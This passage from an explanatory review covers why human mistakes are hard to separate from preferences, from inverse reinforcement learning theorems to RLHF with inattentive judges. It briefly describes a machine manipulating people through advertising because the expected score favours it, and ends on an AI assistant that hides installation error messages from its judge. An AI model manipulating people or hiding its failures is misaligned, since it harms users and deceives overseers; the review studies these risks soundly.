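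The inferred rewards are the most relevant result for value alignment, and they barely changed. Rewards from the new method and the standard one correlated at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Two runs of the same method correlated at 0.80 to 0.85 for pedestrians and 0.83 to 0.88 for drivers. So a better model of foresight changed the predicted behaviour a good deal, but it changed the estimated preferences only slightly more than rerunning the same method did. Under both methods, the reward favoured walking on over waiting in all ten kinds of situation examined, although people more often waited in six of them.

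The standard method may have already found roughly what these people wanted, or both methods may have made the same mistake. We can't tell which from the data, because nobody knows the true reward of a person crossing a simulated road. In the experiments with simulated agents in mazes and grids, the researchers knew the true reward because they had chosen it, but they had also chosen the agents' limits, usually the same ones their method could represent. The experiments that come closest to having both real people and a known reward are those, such as the colour game, where the researchers told people what to aim for.

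## Whether a person's mistakes can be told apart from their preferences

The programs that inferred preferences from donut stops, wasted keys and icy roads all started with a researcher's list of ways a person can go wrong. One program could infer Alice's preference for the café only because its designers had included temptation on the list. Nobody has a complete list for real people. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a machine cannot learn both people's weaknesses and their preferences from watching them alone.

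### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner p is whatever turns R into behaviour, including the person's reasoning, habits and biases. The machine observes only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

Suppose Maya has a free hour every evening. She can read a novel or scroll through her phone, and she always scrolls. At least four explanations fit:

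| What she wants | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Scrolling is worth 1, reading −1 | She picks the best action | A faster phone |
| Scrolling is worth −1, reading 1 | She picks the worst action | Locking the phone away |
| Both are worth 0 | She scrolls, whatever she wants | Nothing in particular |
| Scrolling is worth 0.2, reading 1 | She picks up whatever is nearest, which is the phone | Leaving the novel on her pillow |

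All four predict with certainty that she will scroll, so watching her for a year of evenings does not change the odds between them. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour is enough.

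Watching Maya in more situations would not settle which explanation is right. If she reads when the novel is on her pillow, the first explanation fails as it stands, but others fit. She may want to pick up whatever is nearest and always do so, or she may hate doing that and always do what she hates. The theorem already allows for every such experiment, since it assumes that the machine has complete information about what the person would do in every possible situation. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, several reward functions can also fit the same behaviour, but there it often helps to watch a perfect chooser in enough different environments.

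A machine that decides how Maya spends her hour, but cannot tell which of the first two explanations is right, could lose a lot. If it always has her scroll, it loses nothing under the first explanation and 2 points under the second. If it tosses a coin each evening to decide, it loses an average of 1 point under both. No other policy guarantees a loss smaller than this, which is half of the maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general proof by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the maximum.

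### Why simplicity does not help

The explanation that a person always picks the worst action seems contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask what happens if the machine favours simple pairs of planner and reward. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

The true account of Maya pairs her rewards, R, with a planner that turns them into actions, mistakes included. If every reward is negated and the planner reverses the sign before using it, the new pair produces the same behaviour in every situation and takes only a few more symbols to describe. Those symbols could still matter, because a common way of turning program length into probability halves the probability for each extra bit. But which pair is shorter depends on the programming language, and "pick the smallest" takes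 no more symbols to write than "pick the largest". A machine that relies on simplicity therefore has no good reason to think that Maya wants R rather than its exact opposite.

Three other pairs are even simpler than they look, because each consists of a description of the person's behaviour plus a few lines of code. In the first, she wants nothing and just produces her behaviour. In the second, she wants to do exactly what she does: in each situation, the action she takes is worth 1 and all others are worth 0. In the third, she hates whatever she does and always picks what she hates. No pair that fits her behaviour can be much shorter, because any such pair contains enough information to generate that behaviour.

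A sensible account of a person has to contain more than a contrived one, because it also specifies where she goes wrong and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to give the size of this effect for each person and product. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that the sensible account is longer than the contrived ones, so a preference for simplicity counts against it.

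They argue for this last step but label it a conjecture. A proof would need an exact definition of "sensible", which would probably solve the original problem. Part of their evidence, suggestive at most, is that thinkers have searched for thousands of years without success for a simple rule that separates reason from error. The reversed-sign result does not depend on the conjecture, and it is serious enough on its own, because a machine that gets the sign wrong will work against the person it is meant to serve. Measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem either, because the contrived pairs can be computed about as fast as the behaviour itself.

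None of this makes preferences unknowable. It means that the machine needs information or assumptions that do not come from behaviour. In terms of probability, how well a reward function R explains behaviour π depends on a sum over planners:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

The last factor, P(p), is how plausible each planner was before anyone observed the person's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the gap between behavior and preferences to David Hume's point that no description of what is the case settles what ought to be. People bridge this gap every day when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree, so they must share some starting assumptions.

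### Why better prediction does not help either

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a more practical version of the argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, then trying to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He calls this the easy problem because it removes the limits on data and computing power, but he still considers it wide open.

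Christiano is mainly concerned with machines that are supposed to make better decisions than people. Engineers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate. But a perfectly accurate model of Maya predicts that she will scroll, and a machine that acts on that prediction will scroll on her behalf. To do better, the machine needs a model of her errors, so that it can separate the behaviour it should keep from the behaviour it should throw out. This is why Christiano writes that the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". Training for accuracy cannot produce such a model, because all four explanations of Maya's evenings predict her behaviour equally well.

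Christiano doubts that a model of human errors would be easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. A person's decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, he thinks it is most likely reproductive success, which people do not want a machine to pursue for them.

Christiano grants that inference works in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave almost rationally and a simple error model is about right. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) supports this example by describing a system that inferred the route preferences of Google Maps users from 110 million trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24%. Christiano expects the approach to fail for designing a city or running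 a company. His argument also has less force where people can state the goal exactly. A chess program can beat every human without a theory of human error because the rules define winning, but most of what people want from their lives has no such rules.

### Learning the biases from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses an example to show how a wrong model of a person's errors can mislead a program. A student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but she has underestimated the work and misses the deadline. A program that could explain her behaviour only by a weakness for short-term rewards might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night. It might then delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

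Since nobody can list every human bias, Shah and colleagues tried to have a program learn the planner. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they had to add assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This alone is not enough, because someone who always does the worst thing according to −R is also consistent. So they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the program is given what the person wants in some tasks.

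The planner was a neural network that produced behaviour from a map and a reward function. When some rewards were known, the program adjusted the network until its output matched the person's behaviour on those tasks. It then kept the network fixed and adjusted the rewards on the remaining tasks until the output matched there too. When no rewards were known, the program fitted the network and the rewards together while keeping the network close to optimal planning.

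The "people" were simulated agents moving around a grid. Some gave in to temptation, some misjudged the risk of slipping, and some could see only nearby rewards. Learning the planner gave better estimates of the rewards than relying on a wrong assumption about the agent. But a neural network only approximates planning, and the resulting errors were much larger than the gain. Even when the program was given some of the rewards, an exact planner with a slightly wrong assumption did better. Shah and colleagues recommend a middle course between learning everything from data and writing all the biases in by hand. Better networks may well have reduced the approximation errors since 2019, but an extra assumption is still needed, however good the network is.

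Known rewards are also hard to obtain, except in tasks like the colour game, where the experimenter sets the goal. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that if experimenters inferred people's true rewards themselves, any wrong assumption about people's biases would end up in the data. And as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, people probably have different biases in different tasks, so what a program learns from how someone plays chess may not help it understand how that person saves for retirement.

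### Assuming that people think as well as they can afford to

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose narrowing down the planners by assuming resource rationality. They cautiously suggest that this may avoid the problem that assuming simplicity could not.

Assuming that people are resource-rational, meaning that they make good use of their limited capacity to think, rules out the most dangerous explanation of their behavior, which is that they reliably pick the worst action. Finding the worst action takes as much thinking as finding the best and leads to the worst results, so it is never a sensible use of effort, however much thinking a person can do. Acting purely from habit can still be resource-rational if the habit usually turns out well, because it takes almost no thought. Under this assumption, Maya's scrolling is evidence that picking up whatever is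 nearest has worked tolerably well for her over the years, which is a weaker and more believable conclusion than that she prefers scrolling to reading.

However, assuming that people are resource-rational does not rule out the pair in which a person wants to do exactly what she does. She gets a perfect score with hardly any thought, so she is as resource-rational as anyone could be. The strange part of this explanation is its reward function, which no restriction on planners can exclude. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves note that a utility function can explain any sequence of purchases by giving the highest score to that exact sequence. A machine therefore also needs some idea of the kinds of things people want.

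Effort and indifference can also look alike. If a worker never fills in a form that would pay her $300, she may not care about the money, or she may find the form exhausting. If filling it in takes 4 points of effort, she will leave it blank whether the money is worth 1 point to her or 3. If the form is cut in half and takes only 2 points of effort, she will fill it in if the money is worth 3 points but not if it is worth 1. An observer can therefore tell effort from indifference, but has to know roughly how much effort the thinking takes and see the same stakes at different levels of difficulty.

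Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered the reply that many biases might be good uses of limited computation in the environments where humans evolved. They object that working this out in practice seems extremely difficult, and that it would assume human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are not. People also sometimes think longer than the stakes justify, and a machine that assumed resource rationality would infer that they cared a great deal. Even so, resource rationality is a more promising starting point than simplicity, because it correctly separates what people want from what they want to avoid and gives more weight to decisions they thought about for longer.

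### Building in judgements about what counts as a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann propose giving the machine what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about which wants are likely and which behaviour is roughly rational. They hope that a few of these will be enough for the machine to learn the rest from data.

One proposed way to tell mistakes from preferences is to examine how the person reasons internally. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and of the hands he could hold, only four tens would beat it. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that he is unlikely to have four tens. Or perhaps she is attracted to him, wants him to win, and has concluded from his confident manner that he does have them. Her call fits both motives, even though they are opposites. If Alice were a computer program, someone reading her code might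 be able to tell which motive she had. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it was high, and the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call when it was low. But the reader would need to know which part of the code represents the chance of winning, and finding the equivalent in a human brain is a hard problem in itself.

Assumptions can also come from the way a person's wants depend on each other. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who gets a flu shot because she wants to avoid the flu. The shot's value to her therefore depends on how much she thinks it lowers her risk. If avoiding the flu is worth 50 points to her and she believes the shot cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, the shot is worth 0.06 × 50 = 3 points. A machine can use such links to predict wants that a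 person has never acted on. For example, De Font-Reaulx is confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in their bedroom, because it would threaten their health.

These links alone do not determine the sign of Miriam's values. If getting the flu were good for her and she always chose what was worst for her, the shot would be worth −3 points, and every link between her wants would still hold. But one firm normative assumption, such as that people generally want to stay healthy, fixes the sign of every value linked to it, so fewer such assumptions are needed.

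Someone still has to choose the assumptions, and people judge rationality differently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Two careful designers could watch the same person, make different assumptions, and build machines that pursue different things for her.

### What economists assume

Economists have worked on a similar problem since the 1980s, under the name "dynamic discrete choice". They infer preferences from sequences of decisions, such as when to replace a car, in order to predict how people would respond to a new policy. Rawat and Rust compare this work with inverse reinforcement learning and find that the two fields arrived at almost the same mathematics.

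Under the commonly used Boltzmann formula with β = 1, if someone chooses one option 73% of the time and the other 27%, the first is worth ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1 point, more to her. Her choices reveal only this difference, so values of 1 and 0 fit as well as values of 101 and 100. When today's choice affects tomorrow's options, there are many more unknowns. With just two situations and two actions, behaviour provides two numbers, the probability of the first action in each situation. These give two equations for nine unknowns: four rewards, four beliefs about where the actions lead, and one number for how much she discounts the future.

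To close the gap, economists often assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities (rational expectations) and that the discount rate is known. They may also assume that the reward for one action in each situation is known. For example, in a study of people who read serialised stories, Lee and colleagues set the value of quitting at zero. With two situations and two actions, these assumptions leave two unknown rewards and two equations, and the answer is unique.

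If the known reward is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong preferences. Rawat and Rust also describe a trivial solution that always fits, which is to set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This amounts to assuming that she wants to do whatever she does. Moving her to a new environment can expose the error, because these rewards generally predict different behaviour there from her true ones. Cao and colleagues proved that observing her in two sufficiently different environments is enough to determine her rewards up to a constant. But their proof also assumes that she is trying to maximise her rewards. Someone with the opposite preferences who always chose the worst action would behave just as she does in both environments.

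The same approach can instead identify mistaken beliefs when the reward is known. Anderson and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust discuss, studied professional tennis players and assumed that a server wants to win the game. They could then infer what servers believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chances, and they attributed the servers' suboptimal choices to distorted beliefs. Mistakes can be clearly separated from preferences in this case because there is little doubt that a professional tennis player is trying to win.

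Rawat and Rust acknowledge that there is relatively little work on people who cannot optimise, or on distinguishing that inability from false beliefs. They describe one exception, in which Hoiles and colleagues modelled people who must make an effort to learn what situation they are in, and estimated both those people's rewards and how much effort attention takes.

### What a slightly wrong model costs

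Any practical system will make some slightly wrong assumption about human limits. How much this matters depends on what the error is and how far the machine extrapolates.

Some errors are mild. If someone picks an option 73% of the time and the machine assumes β = 2 when the truth is β = 1, it will estimate that the option is better by 0.5 points when it is really better by 1. The machine still ranks the options correctly, and it will go wrong only when it has to weigh this preference against something else.

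Errors about foresight can grow much larger. Suppose that exercise is worth −1 point to a man today and brings a benefit in 30 days, and that he is indifferent between exercising and not. If he values each day at 95% of the day before, the benefit must be worth about 4.7 points to him when it arrives. A machine that assumes 99% will infer that it is worth only 1.4, which is too low by a factor of 3.4. If the benefit is a year away, the same small error makes the estimate too low by a factor of about 3.4 million. A machine that slightly misjudges someone's patience may therefore estimate her preferences about lunch accurately but be very wrong about what she wants for her old age.

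Chan and colleagues studied the harm done by wrong models more systematically, using simulated people. They changed the standard equation for optimal planning one part at a time to produce eight kinds of irrationality. Some of these simulated people made random errors, some were too optimistic, some overestimated their control over chance events, and some cared too little about the future. A machine that treated a systematically irrational person's mistakes as random could do worse than one that ignored her behaviour and kept its initial guesses about what she wanted. But a machine that assumed the right type of irrationality and the wrong degree still did better than one that assumed random errors. This is encouraging because psychologists know more about what kinds of mistakes people make than about how strongly each individual makes them.

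Chan and colleagues also found that irrational people can be easier to understand than perfectly rational ones, if the machine knows how they are irrational. Suppose one person values tea at 1 point and coffee at 0.9, while another values tea at 1 and coffee at 0. If both choose perfectly, both always take tea, and an observer can't tell them apart. If both make random errors with β = 5, the first takes tea about 62% of the time and the second 99%, so an observer can infer how strongly each prefers tea. Short-sightedness can also make preferences easier to infer. In one of the paper's driving examples, a far-sighted driver merges in the same way whether or not she likes speed, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake on the right.

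In 20 randomly generated worlds with 64 possible reward functions, a machine could infer the reward function better from seven of the eight kinds of irrational behavior than from perfectly rational behavior. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses. Chan and colleagues chose the most informative degree of each bias for this comparison, and many other degrees made inference worse. The machine also knew the exact form of the irrationality, which no machine knows about a real person. The result shows that mistakes can help a machine infer preferences, and that a good model of them is more valuable than it might seem, but it does not show that people's actual mistakes make their preferences easy to infer.

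A wrong model can also do more harm when the machine can influence the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. Even a small doubt about a person's true preferences may be enough to favour manipulation. Suppose a machine assigns a 99% probability to her true preferences being the ones she had before it influenced her, and 1% to their being whatever she seems to want afterwards. If it leaves her alone, she gets 10 points. If it makes her crave something that is very easy to supply, she gets 9.5 points by her old preferences and 100 by her new ones. The machine will manipulate her, because the expected score for doing so is 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100, or about 10.4, compared with 10 for leaving her alone.

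### Whether there is a preference behind the mistakes

The argument so far is based on the assumption that a person has a definite reward function, which their errors obscure. Economists call the attempt to remove these errors preference purification. It can succeed only if the person still has a definite set of preferences once the errors are removed.

The question of what a person really wants may not always have a definite answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions. They also cite a study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Christiano suspects that if cognitive scientists ever reach a conclusion about what people really want, it will be that the question was not well defined.

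Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values when they need to choose, and that sometimes those reasons don't settle which option to prefer. In their example, someone must either stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may understand both options perfectly, make no errors, and still have no preference. If a machine assigned her a reward function anyway, it would not represent a preference she actually has.

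The objection is strongest for choices like hers and much weaker for everyday mistakes. The woman who settled for fast food will go to the bakery once someone tells her that the way in is unlocked, and it hardly matters how or when they tell her. If a person would make the same choice however she learned the relevant facts, there is something stable for a machine to find, even if it is not a complete reward function, but there may not be if her choice would depend on the order in which she learned them. Even a stable choice leaves a question that de Font-Reaulx raises but does not settle. If someone smokes only because he falsely believes that smoking is nearly harmless, should a machine serve the want he has or the one he would have if he knew the truth?

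Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that machines model how people arrive at their preferences. A person first evaluates the options by each of her values separately, then weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and finally decides. Some options may remain unranked, and the machine can represent them that way. For the woman who is considering emigration, it could record that she cares about both freedom and security without inventing an exchange rate between them. This is a good answer to the objection that there is no single reward function to find. But the problem of telling mistakes from values remains, because she could still misjudge how poor she would be if she stayed, and the machine would have to identify this as a factual error rather than a low regard for security.

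A commenter on Christiano's essay suggested that when the machine finds that a preference is undefined or very uncertain, it should protect the person's ability to act for herself, even if this predictably satisfies her preferences less well. This is a normative assumption like the others, and not everyone will share it, but it does not require the machine to guess what she prefers. For the woman who might emigrate, it could mean keeping her passport valid and her savings accessible while she decides.

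## Human judges with limited attention who compare an AI's answers

A company that trains a chatbot pays people to read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. It infers from their picks what a good answer is, and rarely observes people in their daily lives. These judges, called annotators, have limited time for each pair. They can easily tell when an answer is rude or garbled, but they may miss a subtle error that makes it useless.

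### The Bradley–Terry model

RLHF usually turns the judges' picks into rewards with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a reward r and assumes that

$$P(\text{A chosen over B}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

The Bradley–Terry model is the Boltzmann model with two options and β = 1. It is easier to work with using log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two chances. The log odds equal r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>, so a 73–27 split in favour of A again means a difference of about 1 point.

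Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate the method with a question about who is president of South Africa. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the judge preferred GPT-4's answer. Engineers collect many such choices and fit the reward function that makes them most probable. When judges rank several answers at once, engineers often break the ranking into pairs first (*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, 2026). They then train the chatbot on the fitted rewards, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, needs no separate reward model but makes the same assumption about how judges choose.

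If the judges split evenly, the Bradley–Terry model allows only one explanation, which is that the two answers are equally good.

### Two readings of an even split

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a second explanation, that one answer may be much better in ways the judges can't see. Suppose two answers explain how to take a medicine, and one leaves out a dangerous interaction with a common painkiller. A pharmacist would see a huge difference, but a judge with two minutes and no medical training may see two clear, polite answers and choose more or less at random.

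Xing therefore models the judge's choice as

$$\text{log odds} = \text{default} + \text{attention} \times \text{true difference}$$

The true difference, or the judge's deliberative preference, is how much better she would find one answer than the other after considering everything relevant. Attention is a number, zero or higher, that sets how strongly this difference affects her choice. It plays the same role as β in the Boltzmann model, but it can vary between pairs of answers. The default is a pull toward one answer that does not depend on the true difference, such as a habit of picking the longer answer or the one shown first.

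With no default, a true difference of 0.2 and attention of 1 give log odds of 0.2, so 55% of judges pick the better answer. A true difference of 4 and attention of 0.05 also give 55%. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives an estimated difference of 0.2 in both cases.

The idea comes from an economic theory called rational inattention, in which people gather information only while it is worth the effort. In this theory, attention equals 1 divided by the cost of information, so judges are least attentive where checking is hardest. Xing uses the theory to motivate the formula, which follows from it exactly only under special conditions.

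If judges pay the same attention to every pair, all the differences in value are multiplied by the same number and the ranking stays the same. A consistent default towards one kind of answer is more harmful. Suppose judges lean towards long answers, which lowers the log odds of choosing a short answer by 0.8, and the short answer is truly better by 1 point. With attention of 0.5, the log odds for the short answer are 0.5 × 1 − 0.8 = −0.3, so only 43% of judges pick it. A reward function with a bonus for length can fit such choices perfectly, and a chatbot trained on it will learn to be long-winded.

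### Every majority right and the ranking wrong

Uneven attention can distort the ranking even without a default. Suppose judges compare three answers whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. A is the best, but it is so technical that judges find it hard to compare with anything. B and C are plainly written, so judges can easily see that B is better than C. Xing's example has this pattern, where ε is a small positive number:

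| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Log odds after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | −0.67ε |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 2.67ε |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 3.33ε |

All the observed log odds are positive, so a majority of judges prefers the better answer in every pair. But no set of rewards can reproduce these log odds, because the reward differences from A to B, B to C and C back to A must add up to zero, while here the log odds add up to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε. Xing proves that rewards that fit the choices perfectly exist if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle.

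Engineers can still fit the model, and they will get the rewards that come closest. Set the reward for C at 0 and call the other two x and y. When ε is small and judges see each pair equally often, fitting the Bradley–Terry model amounts to minimising

$$(x - y - \varepsilon)^2 + (x - \varepsilon)^2 + (y - 5\varepsilon)^2$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to x and y to zero gives two equations:

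$$2x - y = 2\varepsilon \qquad 2y - x = 4\varepsilon$$

Their solution is x = 8ε/3 and y = 10ε/3, so B gets a higher reward than A because of its large margin over C, even though A beats B directly. The reversal does not require a tiny ε. At ε = 0.4, 60% of judges prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. The fitted rewards are then about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B.

More labels would not help, because the method gives this result even with unlimited data, but changing how often each pair is shown might. For small ε, if the company showed B and C together less than a third as often as each of the other pairs, the ranking fitted to the same judges' choices would put A first. So the fitted ranking partly reflects which comparisons the company asks for.

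Xing mentions newer methods that don't use a single reward and instead look for an answer that no other answer beats. Such a method would choose A here. But it relies on the majorities being right, so it would still choose the long-winded answer that 57% of judges prefer.

### What more labels can and cannot settle

If judges favour A over B by 60–40, the log odds are about 0.4. A could be better by 0.4 with attention of 1, or by 4 with attention of 0.1. B could also be better by 1, if attention is 1 and judges have a default of 1.4 towards A. Xing proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the labels exactly. Even if judges have no defaults, any rewards that favour the majority's choice in each pair will fit the labels. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about behaviour in general, a larger reward model cannot solve this problem, because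 the labels don't contain the missing information.

Low attention is expensive even when nothing is ambiguous. Suppose there is no default, the engineers know the level of attention and the size of the difference, and they only want to find out which answer is better. To keep the chance of error at or below α, they need at least this many labels:

$$n \geq \frac{4(1 - 2\alpha)^2}{\text{attention}^2 \times \text{difference}^2}$$

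With a 5% chance of error and a difference of 1, the judges must provide at least 4 labels when their attention is 1, 324 when it is 0.1, and 32,400 when it is 0.01.

This is a problem for methods that try to save money by choosing which pairs to ask about. Liu and colleagues explain that, other things being equal, a label is most informative under the Bradley–Terry model when the outcome is hard to predict. But if the outcome is hard to predict because the judges cannot see the difference between the answers, the company will be paying for random labels. Xing concludes that better oversight has to raise judges' attention on the comparisons that matter. Debate could do this by having AIs criticise each other's answers in front of a judge and point out what she would have missed.

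### Evidence from votes and response times

Xing applied the cycle test to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two language models' answers. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The cyclic share, the part of the variation in log odds that no set of rewards can reproduce, was 4.2%. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, random noise would produce an average share of 2.5% and would produce a share of 4.2% or more less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008).

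A single score per model therefore fits closely, but not exactly. For comparison, the cyclic share in the three-answer example is 31%. The result weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. As Xing acknowledges, uneven attention is only one possible cause of the cycles, because the votes combine many questions and many people. Voters with consistent but different tastes can also produce cycles as a group. The scores could also be wrong even when the cyclic share is small, since a consistent bias towards long answers would produce no cycles.

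The second study used an existing dataset in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true difference in closeness, and some people were six times as sensitive to it as others. The choices showed which bar was closer but almost nothing about how much closer it was. Response times gave some information about the size of the difference, since people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Looking at one bar for a second longer was associated with about as large a change in the odds of choosing it as a full step in closeness, although people may look longer at a bar because they are about to choose it.

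*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that recording how long judges take costs almost nothing, and that earlier work used response times to learn preferences from much less data. Xing's hope that response times could also separate a near tie from a large difference that judges fail to see seems too optimistic. In the model used by *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), a judge accumulates evidence at a rate equal to the reward difference, plus random noise, and answers when the evidence reaches a threshold. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals twice that rate. But if low attention slows the accumulation, the rate is attention × difference, and response times reveal only the same product as the choices do. To separate the two, a company needs an independent measure of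 attention, which it could get, for example, by mixing in pairs whose true difference it already knows.

### Giving less weight to judgements that look biased

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tried asking an AI which judgements to trust. One of their examples is the Linda problem, a psychology question about an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

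For each judgement, an AI estimates the probability D that the judge's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The method then gives the judgement its own β:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

Here θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, β is 0.98 for a judgement with D = 0.1 and 0.02 for one with D = 0.9. The rating depends on the answer the judge chose, so a statistician's correct answer to the Linda problem keeps nearly full weight.

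Suppose three judges choose the biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. If β is 1 for everyone, the fitted reward for the biased answer is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1 points. If β is 0.1 for everyone, the gap is about 11 points. The biased answer ranks first whatever β the judges share. But if the biased judgements have a β of 0.1 and the correct one has a β of 0.9, the correct answer gets the higher reward. This is because, when the two rewards start out equal, each judgement shifts them in proportion to its β, and the three biased judgements have a combined β of only 0.3.

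Horter and colleagues tested this on two collections of questions designed to trigger biases. The larger one, CogBias, has about 30,000 cases. They simulated the judges by labelling the biased answer as preferred more often than the correct one, then trained a language model on the labels. On new questions, the trained models gave the correct answer this often:

| Biased labels per correct label | Fixed β = 1 | Adjusted β |
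|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The same model was right 42.4% of the time before this training, so the adjusted labels improved it even when most of them were wrong. On the smaller collection, BRU, the adjusted method scored 49.2% and the fixed methods about 10%, but BRU had only 21 test questions.

These gains depend on how well the rating AI identifies each bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the AI identified more than 85% of the time, but it barely changed for the four kinds where the AI was close to guessing. The researchers used 20 examples of each bias to check whether the AI's ratings were backwards, and reversed them where they were. Without that check, the method could reduce accuracy. In the example with four judges, backwards ratings would give the biased judgements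 a combined pull of 2.7 and the correct one 0.1.

Horter and colleagues found that the adjustment still did more good than harm when they added random errors to the ratings. But an AI trained on human judgements may share the judges' biases and so tend to approve of the same mistakes, which is a harder problem than random error. The experiment also used questions with known right answers and did not use any real judge's preferences. Horter and colleagues recognise that letting an AI overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism, but reply that they overrule preferences only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

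### What the judge expects the AI to do next

A judge's choice can also depend on what she thinks the AI is capable of. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two videos of a self-driving car. The car takes a short road along a cliff in the first video and a longer road away from the edge in the second. A judge who trusts the car prefers the first video, while one who thinks it may swerve prefers the second, even if both care equally about time and safety.

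If the judge trusts the car too much, training on her preferences may send it over the cliff. Dandekar and colleagues tested this with simulated judges and an agent crossing a grid with cliffs, varying how often the agent moved at random. When it made no random moves, the agent averaged 7.9 if trained by judges who knew this and 3.5 if trained by judges who expected 10% random moves. When half its moves were random, it averaged −7.4 with judges who knew this and −8.5 with judges who expected none. But when 10% of its moves were random, it did better with judges who expected none, averaging 3.1, than with judges who knew the true rate, averaging 1.5.

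Dandekar and colleagues then asked people to compare pairs of videos of a simulated car. In each pair, one video showed faster driving and the other more cautious driving, both legal. Beforehand, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it crash, and some watched nothing. The study recruited 259 people and analysed 138 after attention checks and balancing the groups. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched nothing. The analysis also used only answers given with extreme confidence. Still, the result suggests that a preference for slow driving can reflect distrust of the car as well as a liking for caution.

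Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing judges how the AI currently behaves before asking for their preferences. They recommend a representative sample that includes the AI's failures, because a company could easily manipulate judges by showing them only the successes.

### Judges who see only part of what the AI did

More attention will not help a judge who cannot see the evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the user. A judge who sees a log without errors has to guess whether the installation worked.

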